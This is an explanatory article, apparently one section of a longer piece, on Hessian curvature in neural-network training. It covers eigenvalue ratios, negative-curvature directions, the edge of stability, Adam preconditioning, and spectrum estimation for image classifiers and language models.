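To measure curvature on a wider scale, the researchers also fitted a parabola to the true loss along each eigenvector, once for α between −0.1 and 0.1 and once for α between −1 and 1. The fitted curvature was higher than the Hessian's eigenvalue in every direction, and the difference was much larger where the eigenvalue was negative.

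Part of this difference follows from how the directions are chosen. The bottom eigenvector has the lowest curvature of any direction at θ. At a nearby point, some other direction probably has the lowest curvature, so if λmin is about the same at both points, the curvature along the original eigenvector must be higher there. Likewise, the curvature along the top eigenvector should tend to fall.

The parabola fits don't show that fall, although the overestimate along the top eigenvector at step 50 suggests it. Measurements on other networks show it more clearly. In *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022) trained VGG11, ResNet18 and DenseNet121 image classifiers with gradient descent until the loss stopped falling or nearly did, then plotted the loss along the gradient. Close to the minimum, the loss curved upward but grew more slowly than a quadratic. Over a wider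 range, VGG11's minimum was a small, sharp well inside a large, flat one. They conclude that the quadratic approximation holds only in a very small region.

The direction in which the loss rises most steeply can also change with distance. For a VGG-16 classifier trained on CIFAR-100, Granziol and colleagues found that training loss rose most steeply along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, 6.88, only very close to the trained network. Slightly farther out, it rose more steeply along directions with eigenvalues of 2.67 and 2.35.

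The drop in curvature can keep training from diverging. On a quadratic, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the displacement along the top eigenvector by 1 − ηλmax at each step. If λmax exceeds 2/η, the displacement changes sign each step and grows without limit. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) shows that on a network's loss, the cubic term of the Taylor expansion lowers the curvature as this oscillation grows, until the steps are stable again. Third derivatives therefore also matter in directions of strong positive curvature, even where a quadratic approximation looks acceptable.

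### Whether directions keep their curvature during training

Training moves the weights, so an eigenvector computed at one step may soon be out of date. How much the Hessian changes depends on the third derivative of the loss and on how far the weights have moved.

Curvature along the LeNet's top eigenvectors stayed high through training, while curvature along a bottom eigenvector often turned positive. Alain and colleagues plotted this over 10,000 training steps, using top eigenvectors computed at steps 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 and a bottom eigenvector computed at step 2,500. They picked some of the plots by eye but considered them representative. They concluded that an optimizer could feasibly estimate the top directions over many steps, but not the bottom ones.

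The top eigenvector may be less stable than this suggests. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca, 2026) tracked it in small fully connected networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. Training ran for 100,000 steps from five random starts. The paper compared the squared distance between the top eigenvectors at two times in training with the distance between those of unrelated random networks.

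With stochastic gradient descent, the distance leveled off below the random baseline, so the eigenvector's direction partly stabilized. With Adam, which uses a separate step size for each weight, the distance leveled off close to the baseline, so the later eigenvector was almost unrelated to the earlier one.

The two groups measured different things, so their results need not conflict, even though RMSProp resembles Adam. If the two largest eigenvalues are 10 and 9, their eigenvectors can trade places completely while the curvature along the old top eigenvector falls only from 10 to 9. A direction can therefore keep most of its curvature after it stops being the top eigenvector. Marjankowska and colleagues note that the space spanned by the leading eigenvectors can be stable even when the individual eigenvectors are not.

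### How far to step

An optimizer that uses curvature needs to know how far to move along each eigenvector. The quadratic's answer comes from minimizing

L(θ) − α(gᵀv)² + ½α²λ(gᵀv)²,

which gives α = 1/λ when λ is positive. When λ is negative, the quadratic has no minimum, and α = 1/λ is the top of a hill. Researchers have suggested using 1/|λ| instead.

Alain and colleagues searched along each eigenvector for the step size α that lowered the LeNet's loss most. For positive eigenvalues λ, the best α was close to 1/λ. For negative eigenvalues, it seemed unrelated to λ and was much larger than 1/|λ|. They suggest that an optimizer may need further information, such as the third derivative, to choose the step size.

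The two-weight network behaves similarly along its diagonal. If both weights equal s, the curvature is 3s² − 1 and the best downhill step has α = 1/(s(1 + s)):

| s | λ along the diagonal | 1/\|λ\| | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.97 | 1.03 | 9.09 |
| 0.3 | −0.73 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 4.00 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.43 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 1.1 | 2.63 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

In the last two rows, 1/λ is within about 20 percent of the best step. Where the curvature is negative, 1/|λ| can be far too short or far too long. The best step depends on the distance to the solution at s = 1, which can't be determined from the curvature at the starting point.

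The same searches measured how much each direction could lower the LeNet's loss. The largest single reductions came from directions with negative eigenvalues, and these stayed about the same size throughout training. The reductions from directions with positive eigenvalues shrank during training, but their total was still larger because there were far more of these directions. Alain and colleagues took this as a sign that current optimizers make poor use of negative curvature.

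These totals are only a rough guide. Gains along separate eigenvectors add up exactly only on a quadratic, and the searches left out more than 99.99 percent of the eigenvalues, all of them very small. Each gain also depends on the slope along that direction as well as the curvature. Alain and colleagues computed the eigenvectors on a fixed 5 percent of the training images. They compared the ten largest and ten smallest eigenvalues, and their eigenvectors, with those from the full training set and found them close enough for their purposes. They studied only one architecture with one optimizer, almost entirely on one dataset, and don't claim that the results hold for others.

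### A lower loss close to a trained DenseNet

Moving along a direction of negative curvature also greatly reduced the training loss of a much larger classifier, DenseNet-121, which has about 7 million weights. On Böttcher and Wheeler's eigenvector slice, the lowest loss was at a distance of about 0.2 along the bottom eigenvector. It was less than a tenth of the loss at the trained network, and less than a tenth of the lowest loss on their random slice.

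A small eigenvalue ratio, such as this network's 5.6 percent, doesn't show that negative directions are unimportant. The ratio compares how sharply the loss bends at one point, while the possible reduction in loss also depends on how far the downward bend continues and how much loss remains.

The eigenvalue alone would not have predicted this gain. If the curvature stayed at −109.1, moving 0.2 would lower the loss by ½ × 109.1 × 0.2² ≈ 2.18. Guessing at random among CIFAR-10's ten classes gives a cross-entropy of 2.30, so a well-trained network's loss is already below 2.18. The quadratic approximation must have become inaccurate well before 0.2.

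ResNet-56 gained little along its bottom eigenvector. The cubic error bound suggests why its gain could be much smaller than DenseNet-121's. At a point with zero slope, the largest drop the bound guarantees along the bottom eigenvector is ⅔|λmin|³/M². If M were the same for both networks, this drop would be about 290 times larger for DenseNet-121, although its λmin is only about 7 times as negative. Nobody has measured M for these networks, so this is only an illustration.

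At the point with the lower training loss, DenseNet-121 had a large loss on the 10,000 test images, so it was not a better classifier there. Böttcher and Wheeler warn that using such directions requires balancing training performance against test performance. They expect the directions to be most useful where the only goal is to fit a function as closely as possible, as in some control problems. The effect on test loss may differ between networks, since Granziol and colleagues found that moving along some directions with negative eigenvalues lowered the test loss of their VGG-16.

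Researchers can check for such a gain with little extra computation. Computing the bottom eigenvector takes many Hessian-vector products, but evaluating the loss at 41 points along it takes only 41 forward passes over the data. A plot of these losses shows where the downward bend ends and how much the loss falls, neither of which appears on a ratio map.

### Predicting the loss of a language model

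Quadratics can also work over long stretches of training. Meterez and colleagues tested this on their language model, which they trained on 3 billion tokens of text. They saved the model after each tenth of training. From each checkpoint, they trained for up to another 10 percent of the token budget, but replaced the loss with one of two simpler functions:

- "Prox" replaces the network with its linear approximation at the checkpoint and keeps the cross-entropy penalty.
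- "Quad" also replaces the penalty with a quadratic, so that the loss has a fixed curvature matrix, the Gauss-Newton matrix G.

Everything else stayed the same, including the optimizer's internal state and the learning rate schedule. The researchers then put the resulting weights into the real network and measured its loss on held-out text. A prediction counted as accurate as long as its error was at most 10 percent of the true decrease in loss since the checkpoint.

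The table shows how long the predictions stayed accurate, as a percentage of the full token budget. The batch sizes are in sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the maximum possible value is 10.

| Checkpoint | Prox, batch 1 | Quad, batch 1 | Prox, batch 64 | Quad, batch 64 | Prox, batch 1,024 | Quad, batch 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
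| 50% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 70% | 4.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 10.0 | 5.8 |

Early in training, both approximations failed almost immediately. From the 80 percent checkpoint on, the quad approximation stayed accurate for 5.2 to 10 percent of the training budget, or roughly 150 to 300 million tokens.

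Prox usually lasted longer than quad because it keeps the exact penalty. Sao (2026), in *Ghosts of Softmax*, describes a property of cross-entropy that may explain part of the gap. With two classes and a linearized network, the penalty along a step has the form log(1 + eˣ), apart from a linear term. This function is smooth for all real x, but 1 + eˣ is zero at the complex number x = iπ. As a result, its Taylor series around zero converges only for |x| < π:

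| x | True value | Quadratic | With the next nonzero term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.313 | 1.318 | 1.313 |
| π | 3.18 | 3.50 | 2.99 |
| 2π | 6.29 | 8.77 | 0.65 |

The quadratic approximation is already poor at 2π, and adding another term makes it worse. For a network with more classes, Sao proves that if the logits (the network's raw class scores) change linearly along the step, the series converges at least up to a distance of π/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the fastest and slowest rates at which an example's logits change. This limit doesn't depend on the Hessian's eigenvalues, so a nearly flat surface can still have a short range of convergence.

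Sao tested the limit by taking single steps of various lengths from six small trained networks. None failed when the step was shorter than π/Δ, and failures appeared at one to ten times that length. The test measures when a step damages a network, not how well a quadratic fits. Meterez and colleagues didn't measure Δ, so its role in their results is unknown.

G has no negative eigenvalues, so quad's success late in training shows that a convex model can predict how the loss falls along the training path. This supports the practical use of a small eigenvalue ratio, since negative curvature apparently had little effect on late progress. Following the negative directions might still have lowered the loss further. If Adam makes little use of them, as Alain and colleagues suspected was true of current optimizers, a model without them would still predict its progress.

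The windows are also measured in tokens, not distance in weight space. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule and had fallen to roughly an eighth of its peak by the 90 percent checkpoint, so the same number of tokens probably moved the weights less than earlier in training. When Meterez and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, the approximations tracked the true loss very poorly, even late in training. They suspect that the instability at λmax = 2/η contributes to this. With both schedules, they evaluated a running average of the weights over about 4 percent of the budget, which smooths out oscillations that a quadratic might get wrong.

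Meterez and colleagues tested one architecture at one size with one optimizer, and they leave the part of the Hessian that G omits to future work. Measuring the true loss along the bottom eigenvector at the same checkpoints would show whether the language model's training loss can be reduced in directions that quad leaves out, as it can for LeNet and DenseNet-121.

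## What changes the ratio besides convexity

Two settings of a network's weights can compute the same function but have very different eigenvalue ratios. The ratio also depends on training, because the learning rate and batch size limit how large λmax can become.

### The scale of the weights

In the two-weight network, the loss L = ½(ab − 1)² depends only on the product ab. At every point in this table, ab is 0.25 and the loss is 0.281:

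| Weights (a, b) | λmax | λmin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.33 |
| (1, 0.25) | 1.22 | −0.15 | 0.13 |
| (2, 0.125) | 4.06 | −0.046 | 0.011 |
| (5, 0.05) | 25.01 | −0.0075 | 0.0003 |

The ratio falls about a thousandfold without any change in what the network computes.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) derives how rescaling a ReLU network's weights changes its Hessian. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the network's output unchanged, but turns the Hessian H into DHD. D is a diagonal matrix with 1/α for each weight that was multiplied by α, and α for each weight that was divided by α. After a weight is multiplied by α, changing it by t has the same effect as changing it by t/α did before.

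Going from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.25), α is 2 and D = diag(½, 2), so

- H has rows (0.25, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.25);
- DHD has rows (0.0625, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1).

By Sylvester's law of inertia, H and DHD have the same number of negative eigenvalues. Rescaling therefore can't create or remove negative curvature, but it can make that curvature large or negligible relative to λmax.

Dinh and colleagues questioned the idea that flat minima generalize better than sharp ones. They proved that at any minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network where the Hessian is nonzero, rescaling the weights can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue exceed any chosen number. The rescaled network makes the same predictions, so it generalizes equally well.

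Similarly, rescaling can push the ratio toward zero. As α grows, the second layer's block of the Hessian grows as α² and outweighs the rest. With a convex penalty, this block has no negative eigenvalues because the output is linear in the last layer's weights. So unless the block is zero, the ratio shrinks toward zero however strongly the original surface curved downward.

Training is unlikely to produce such extreme cases by itself. With very small steps, gradient descent on the two-weight network keeps a² − b² constant, so any initial imbalance persists but doesn't grow. Weight decay shrinks it. Smaller differences in scale can still affect a comparison between networks with different initializations or amounts of weight decay.

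### Normalizing the plane does not normalize the Hessian

With batch normalization, doubling a filter's weights leaves the loss almost unchanged but cuts the curvature with respect to those weights to a quarter. Doubling every filter's weights would reduce all these curvatures by the same factor, so the ratio within that part of the Hessian would not change. Doubling only some filters' weights can move the ratio either way. Suppose one filter contributes an eigenvalue of 10, another contributes −1, and the Hessian has no cross terms between them. Doubling the first filter's weights raises the ratio from 0.1 to 0.4, while doubling the second's lowers it to 0.025.

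Training settings change the size of filters. In Li and colleagues' unnormalized plots, weight decay reversed which VGG-9 solution looked sharper, and they explained this by filter size. Small batches mean more updates per epoch, so weight decay shrinks the weights more often. A fixed step then changes a small filter by a larger fraction.

Filter normalization corrects for this in a loss plot, but it doesn't rescale the Hessian used in a ratio map. To normalize the eigenvalues too, we can replace H with SHS, where S is a diagonal matrix whose entry for each weight is the norm of that weight's filter. If a rescaling multiplies a filter by α, the factor of α in S cancels the factor of 1/α in D. In the two-weight network, with each weight treated as a filter, SHS has eigenvalues 0.1875 and −0.0625 at every point in the table, so the ratio is always 0.33.

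This adds almost no computation. The program multiplies v by S, computes one Hessian-vector product, and multiplies the result by S again. Li and colleagues mapped the eigenvalues of the ordinary Hessian, so some of the differences between their maps may be due to weight scale.

### The learning rate can set λmax

On a quadratic, gradient descent with learning rate η is stable for λmax up to 2/η, which is 20 at η = 0.1 and 200 at η = 0.01. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that when networks are trained on their full dataset, λmax typically rises until it reaches this limit, then usually stays at or just above it. They call the rise "progressive sharpening" and the later regime "the edge of stability".

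In one experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 200 units was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01. Once λmax passed 200, the weights began to oscillate along the top eigenvector. The oscillations grew until the loss jumped about 215 steps later. But training didn't diverge, and the loss kept falling, though unevenly.

Cutting the learning rate shows that the optimizer was keeping λmax low. When Cohen and colleagues lowered η from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000, λmax immediately began to rise again and stopped only when it reached the new edge of stability. In a VGG network trained with extremely small steps, λmax rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

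The denominator of the eigenvalue ratio can therefore reflect the learning rate. If two networks had a λmin of −1 and trained at the edge of stability, the ratio would be 0.05 at η = 0.1 and 0.005 at η = 0.01. The second surface would look ten times closer to convex even though λmin was the same. In real training, λmin may also change with the learning rate.

Cohen and colleagues found that λmax typically drops at the end of training with cross-entropy. As the network becomes confident, the second derivative of the penalty, which enters the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian, shrinks. The drop in λmax doesn't necessarily raise the ratio, because the output errors that can create negative curvature shrink too. With two classes and a probability p for the right answer, the second derivative is p(1 − p) and the error is 1 − p. At p = 0.99, these are 0.0099 and 0.01.

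Li and colleagues trained with Nesterov momentum, for which Cohen and colleagues derive a different threshold,

(1/η) · (2 + 2β)/(1 + 2β),

where β is the momentum parameter. At β = 0.9, a common choice, the threshold is about 14 for η = 0.1 and 136 for η = 0.01. These values apply only to the early part of Li and colleagues' training. Three tenfold cuts brought a starting rate of 0.1 down to 0.0001, where the threshold is about 13,600, so λmax had room to rise after each cut.

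The λmax of 5,007.9 that Böttcher and Wheeler found for ResNet-56 is below that final threshold. Their value for the version without skip connections, about 50 million, is thousands of times the threshold. Training could hardly have remained stable on a loss with that much curvature. One possible explanation is that they computed the Hessian with batch normalization in evaluation mode, while the optimizer used training mode.

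Li and colleagues trained some networks without skip connections at a lower starting learning rate, but nobody has shown that this affected their maps. Judging by its test error, the ResNet-56 without skip connections in their plots started at 0.1, as did the version with them.

### Minibatches lower the limit

Most training uses minibatches, whose noise can lower the largest stable curvature. Suppose a network has one weight w and two training examples, whose losses are 0 and cw². Their curvatures are 0 and 2c, so the full loss has curvature c. Full-batch gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηc at each step and is stable up to c = 2/η. With one random example per step, each step either leaves w unchanged or multiplies it by 1 − 2ηc. This is stable only up to c = 1/η, half the full-batch limit.

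Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, propose a quantity that replaces λmax in this setting. Batch sharpness is the curvature of each minibatch's loss along that minibatch's own gradient, averaged over minibatches:

E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²].

Here g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian for a random minibatch B. In the one-weight example, only the second training example produces a gradient, so batch sharpness is 2c, which equals 2/η exactly when training reaches its stability limit.

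Andreyev and Beneventano trained several architectures on subsets of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there at every batch size they tried. The full-batch λmax leveled off below that, and it was lower for smaller batches. A smaller batch could therefore raise the eigenvalue ratio without making the surface curve downward more strongly.

The effect can be small. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), training at η = 0.01 with batches of 100 gave a λmax of about 200, compared with about 208 for full-batch gradient descent. With batches of 2,000, the difference nearly disappeared. Batch sharpness with the smaller batches was about 183, in this case lower than λmax.

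An oscillating loss doesn't show that minibatch training has reached a curvature limit. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) points out that oscillations can have other causes, such as gradients that differ between batches even where the surface is nearly flat. Andreyev and Beneventano suggest testing for a curvature limit by raising the learning rate or reducing the batch size. If curvature is the limit, training jumps away from its current region, whereas oscillations caused by noise only grow and then settle at a new size.

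### The ratio in language model training

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the eigenvalue ratio, which they call saddleness, while training language models with up to 787 million weights. The ratio was below 0.1 after learning-rate warmup. Even so, they found that negative curvature made the quadratic approximation diverge at any learning rate, while the real training remained stable. They call this the edge of convexity.

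A small ratio r delays this divergence but doesn't prevent it. For gradient descent at the edge of stability, λmax = 2/η, so η|λmin| = 2r. On the quadratic, each step multiplies the displacement along the bottom eigenvector by 1 + η|λmin| = 1 + 2r. The displacement grows tenfold in about 13 steps if r is 0.1, 116 steps if r is 0.01 and 1,150 steps if r is 0.001.

After compensating for the negative curvature, Cai and colleagues varied the learning rate on the quadratic. In one example, the quadratic was as stable as the real loss at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times. This kind of edge was common, but it disappeared when the learning rate became low enough or the batch size fell below a threshold.

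Meterez and colleagues dispute the result for small batches. They argue that Cai and colleagues' simulations, which ran for at most 50 steps, processed too little text at small batch sizes to detect instability. They ran their own simulations for up to 10 percent of the training tokens, multiplying both the learning rate and the batch size by factors from ¼ to 4. With batches of 1 and 64 sequences, stability depended mainly on the learning rate divided by the batch size, but with batches of 1,024 it depended on the learning rate alone. All the models trained within a factor of two of instability.

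The two groups agree that training leaves the edge of stability as the learning rate decays, and that curvature then grows again. A ratio measured at the end of training therefore partly reflects the learning rate schedule.

### Curvature in Adam's units

A direction that is steep for gradient descent may not be steep for Adam. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by √ν + ε, where ν is a running average of the squared gradient and ε is a tiny constant. If P is the diagonal matrix of these divisors, the preconditioned Hessian is P⁻¹H, which has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix P⁻¹ᐟ²HP⁻¹ᐟ².

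The preconditioned Hessian is another case of DHD, with D = P⁻¹ᐟ², so preconditioning keeps the number of negative eigenvalues but can greatly change their sizes. Suppose H has eigenvalues of 10 and −0.001 along two individual weights, and preconditioning divides them by 1 and 0.00001. The eigenvalues become 10 and −100, and the ratio rises from 0.0001 to 10.

Meterez and colleagues found something similar in their language model. The negative eigenvalues of the preconditioned Hessian were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and significantly larger at 1,024. The corresponding eigenvectors lay almost entirely in the layers that feed the hidden neurons of the transformer's feed-forward blocks.

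They suggest that nearly dead neurons cause these eigenvalues. A neuron that is almost never active gets almost no gradient, so ν for its weights decays toward zero. Dividing by √ν + ε then magnifies any curvature those weights have. At a batch size of 1,024, the largest positive outliers also lay in this layer, which fits the explanation.

The researchers didn't test this hypothesis directly, but they saw a related problem in their stability simulations. With ν frozen, rare words or rarely active neurons could cause enormous steps, and nearly every run diverged after a single spike. They had to remove the 1 percent of sequences with the most extreme curvature before the simulations gave useful results.

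If the hypothesis is right, a ratio above 1 for the preconditioned Hessian may reflect a small group of almost unused weights rather than the whole surface. Comparing it with a ratio for the ordinary Hessian, the relevant matrix for plain gradient descent, would also be misleading. Even Meterez and colleagues' "raw" Hessian includes the fixed learning rate multipliers they gave different layers.

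### Estimating the whole spectrum

The ratio uses only two eigenvalues out of millions or billions. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates how the others are distributed, using the same Hessian-vector products:

1. Draw a random unit vector v.
2. Run m Lanczos steps from v to get the small matrix T.
3. Compute the Ritz values τ₁, …, τ_m and the corresponding unit eigenvectors of T.
4. Give each Ritz value a weight equal to the square of its eigenvector's first entry. The weights add up to one.
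5. Multiply each weight by d to estimate how many eigenvalues lie near that Ritz value.
6. If necessary, repeat with other random vectors and average the results.

The first entry of T's eigenvector is the component of the Ritz vector along v. Its square is the weight, which shows how much of v belongs to the part of the spectrum near the Ritz value. A random vector has, on average, an equal share of its squared length along every eigenvector, so the weight reflects how many eigenvalues the Ritz value represents.

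For H = diag(10, 1, 0, −1) and the start vector (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, two steps gave Ritz values of 9.81 and −0.13, with weights 0.265 and 0.735. Multiplying the weights by four gives about one eigenvalue near 9.81 and about three near −0.13, which is a good summary of a spectrum with one eigenvalue at 10 and three around zero. Only one eigenvalue is actually negative, however, so counting all three as negative would be wrong.

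With m steps, the estimate matches the first 2m − 1 moments of the distribution (the averages of λ, λ², λ³ and so on, weighted by v's share along each eigenvector). Meterez and colleagues found that the number of steps mattered more than the number of random vectors. One vector was enough for their model because deep in the spectrum each Ritz value represents a large group of eigenvalues, so the random differences average out.

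### A bulk near zero and a few outliers

*Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) traces most of the dense bulk in a network's Hessian spectrum to weight changes that hardly affect the output.

In a network without activation functions, we can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers without changing the output. With N hidden units, this gives N² independent flat directions at a critical point, where the gradient is zero. ReLU preserves only the N directions that rescale individual units. Kühn and Rosenow gradually turned a small linear network into a ReLU network and found that the other directions became only slightly curved, with curvature growing as the square of the nonlinearity's strength.

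They then trained a ReLU network with 410,880 weights on CIFAR-10. A comparison with a linear network predicted 900 directions of high curvature. The 5,000 leading eigenvectors covered about 95 percent of the space spanned by those directions, so almost all the remaining eigenvectors must lie mainly along directions that are flat in the linear network.

The outliers partly reflect the data, but depth can also produce them. *Depth, Not Data* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies linear networks trained on perfectly balanced data from a special initialization. It proves that the nonzero eigenvalues split into two groups, and that the ratio of the larger eigenvalues to the smaller ones is about the number of layers. The two-weight network has two layers, and its λmax at (1, 1) is 2.

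This could affect comparisons between networks of different depths. If λmax grows with depth while λmin stays the same, the ratio falls even though the negative curvature is unchanged. Deng and colleagues proved their result only for linear networks, where the negative part of the Hessian vanishes as training converges, so it doesn't predict the ratio for a deep image classifier.

The language model of Meterez and colleagues had thousands of large eigenvalues instead of a few. With batches of 1 and 64, the number of large eigenvalues was close to the size of the model's vocabulary, 8,192, and their eigenvectors lay mainly in the layer that scores each possible next token. The remaining eigenvalues fell off gradually as a power law.

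### Very large models

In his HessFormer paper, Granziol estimated the spectrum of a language model with 70 billion weights, a version of Llama that learned from the outputs of a DeepSeek model. Ten Lanczos steps gave these results on two sets of text:

| Text | Lowest Ritz value | Highest Ritz value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText, 25 percent sample | −82,222 | 21,408 | 3.8 |
| RealNews, 1 percent sample | −72,160 | 23,686 | 3.0 |

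Nearly all the weight was on a single Ritz value close to zero, so the extreme values represent very few of the model's 70 billion directions. Some of the extreme values may also be ghosts, because the program didn't reorthogonalize its basis. On RealNews, the second-lowest value was −71,472, but its weight corresponds to only about 0.0001 of an eigenvalue.

The choice of text matters as well as the amount. Granziol also measured Pythia-12B, a language model whose training data is public. Its negative eigenvalues disappeared when he used a larger sample of that data. With text from outside the training data, a larger sample made the eigenvalues smaller overall, but large negative ones remained. A model is likely to make larger errors on unfamiliar text, which gives more weight to the part of the Hessian that can be negative.

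Granziol and Juarev found extremely large negative eigenvalues in an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights. They used the WikiText-2 dataset in sequences of 64 tokens, without reorthogonalization. They inferred from the eigenvalues that the model had failed to memorize this text, and they speculate that this failure might help explain why language models make up facts.

The evidence for this is weak. Granziol and Juarev's ten Lanczos steps give only ten Ritz values, too few to show the shape of the spectrum. Short sequences also give the model little context, which probably increases its errors. Their estimate concerns the loss on WikiText-2, and they don't know what data OpenAI used to train the model, so the estimate doesn't show whether the model's training loss was close to convex.

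### Whether the gradient points along negative curvature

Neither the ratio nor the spectrum shows whether the loss slopes along directions of negative curvature. At (0.5, 0.5) in the two-weight network, the gradient is parallel to the eigenvector of λmin, so gradient descent moves along the direction of negative curvature. At (1.1, 1.1), λmin is also negative, but the gradient is perpendicular to its eigenvector, so gradient descent doesn't move in that direction.

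If Lanczos iteration starts from the gradient instead of a random vector, the weights of the Ritz values measure how much of the gradient's squared length lies in each part of the Hessian's spectrum. Meterez and colleagues did this for their language model and found that the remaining possible reduction in loss was spread over a very large number of directions.

A direction with a tiny negative eigenvalue can still matter for training. *Marginals Before Conditionals* reports a ratio of only about 0.002 on the training plateau, but identifies the direction of this slight negative curvature as the escape direction. When the network left the plateau, λmax jumped to between 30 and 80. After training converged, λmin appeared slightly positive, at about 0.0001, although 50 power iterations may be too few to rule out a small negative value.

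*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a theoretical example. Gradient descent quickly learns the easy features and then approaches a saddle point. With enough training data, the Hessian develops a negative eigenvalue outside the bulk, and its eigenvector points partly toward the features the network hasn't learned yet, but with too little data no eigenvector points toward them.

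### Choosing a measure

Each measure of curvature answers a different question:

| Measure | What it tells us | Effect of rescaling layers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue ratio | How strong the worst downward curvature is beside the strongest upward curvature | Changes | Falls whenever λmax alone grows |
| λmin | Whether the loss curves downward in any direction, and how strongly | Size changes, sign doesn't | Depends on the units of the loss |
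| Share of negative eigenvalues | How many directions curve downward | None | Counts −0.000001 the same as −10 |
| Spectral density | Roughly how many eigenvalues there are of each size | Changes | Blurs the eigenvalues near zero |

Rescaling does not change the share of negative eigenvalues, but this share is hard to estimate for a large network. Most eigenvalues are so close to zero that small errors can change their sign, and stochastic Lanczos quadrature lumps many of them together.

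*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a measure of how evenly curvature is spread across the whole spectrum. It divides each eigenvalue by the sum of all of them and computes the Rényi entropy of the results. Like the ratio, it stays the same when every eigenvalue grows by the same factor. It is less suitable for checking convexity, because entropy applies to proportions, and negative eigenvalues can't be proportions of a total.

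Separate maps of λmin and λmax, computed from both H and the filter-normalized matrix SHS, would be the most informative addition to a ratio map when comparing two networks. If the networks differ in λmax but not in λmin, the cause may be the learning rate, batch size or depth. If the difference disappears in SHS, it came from the scale of the weights.
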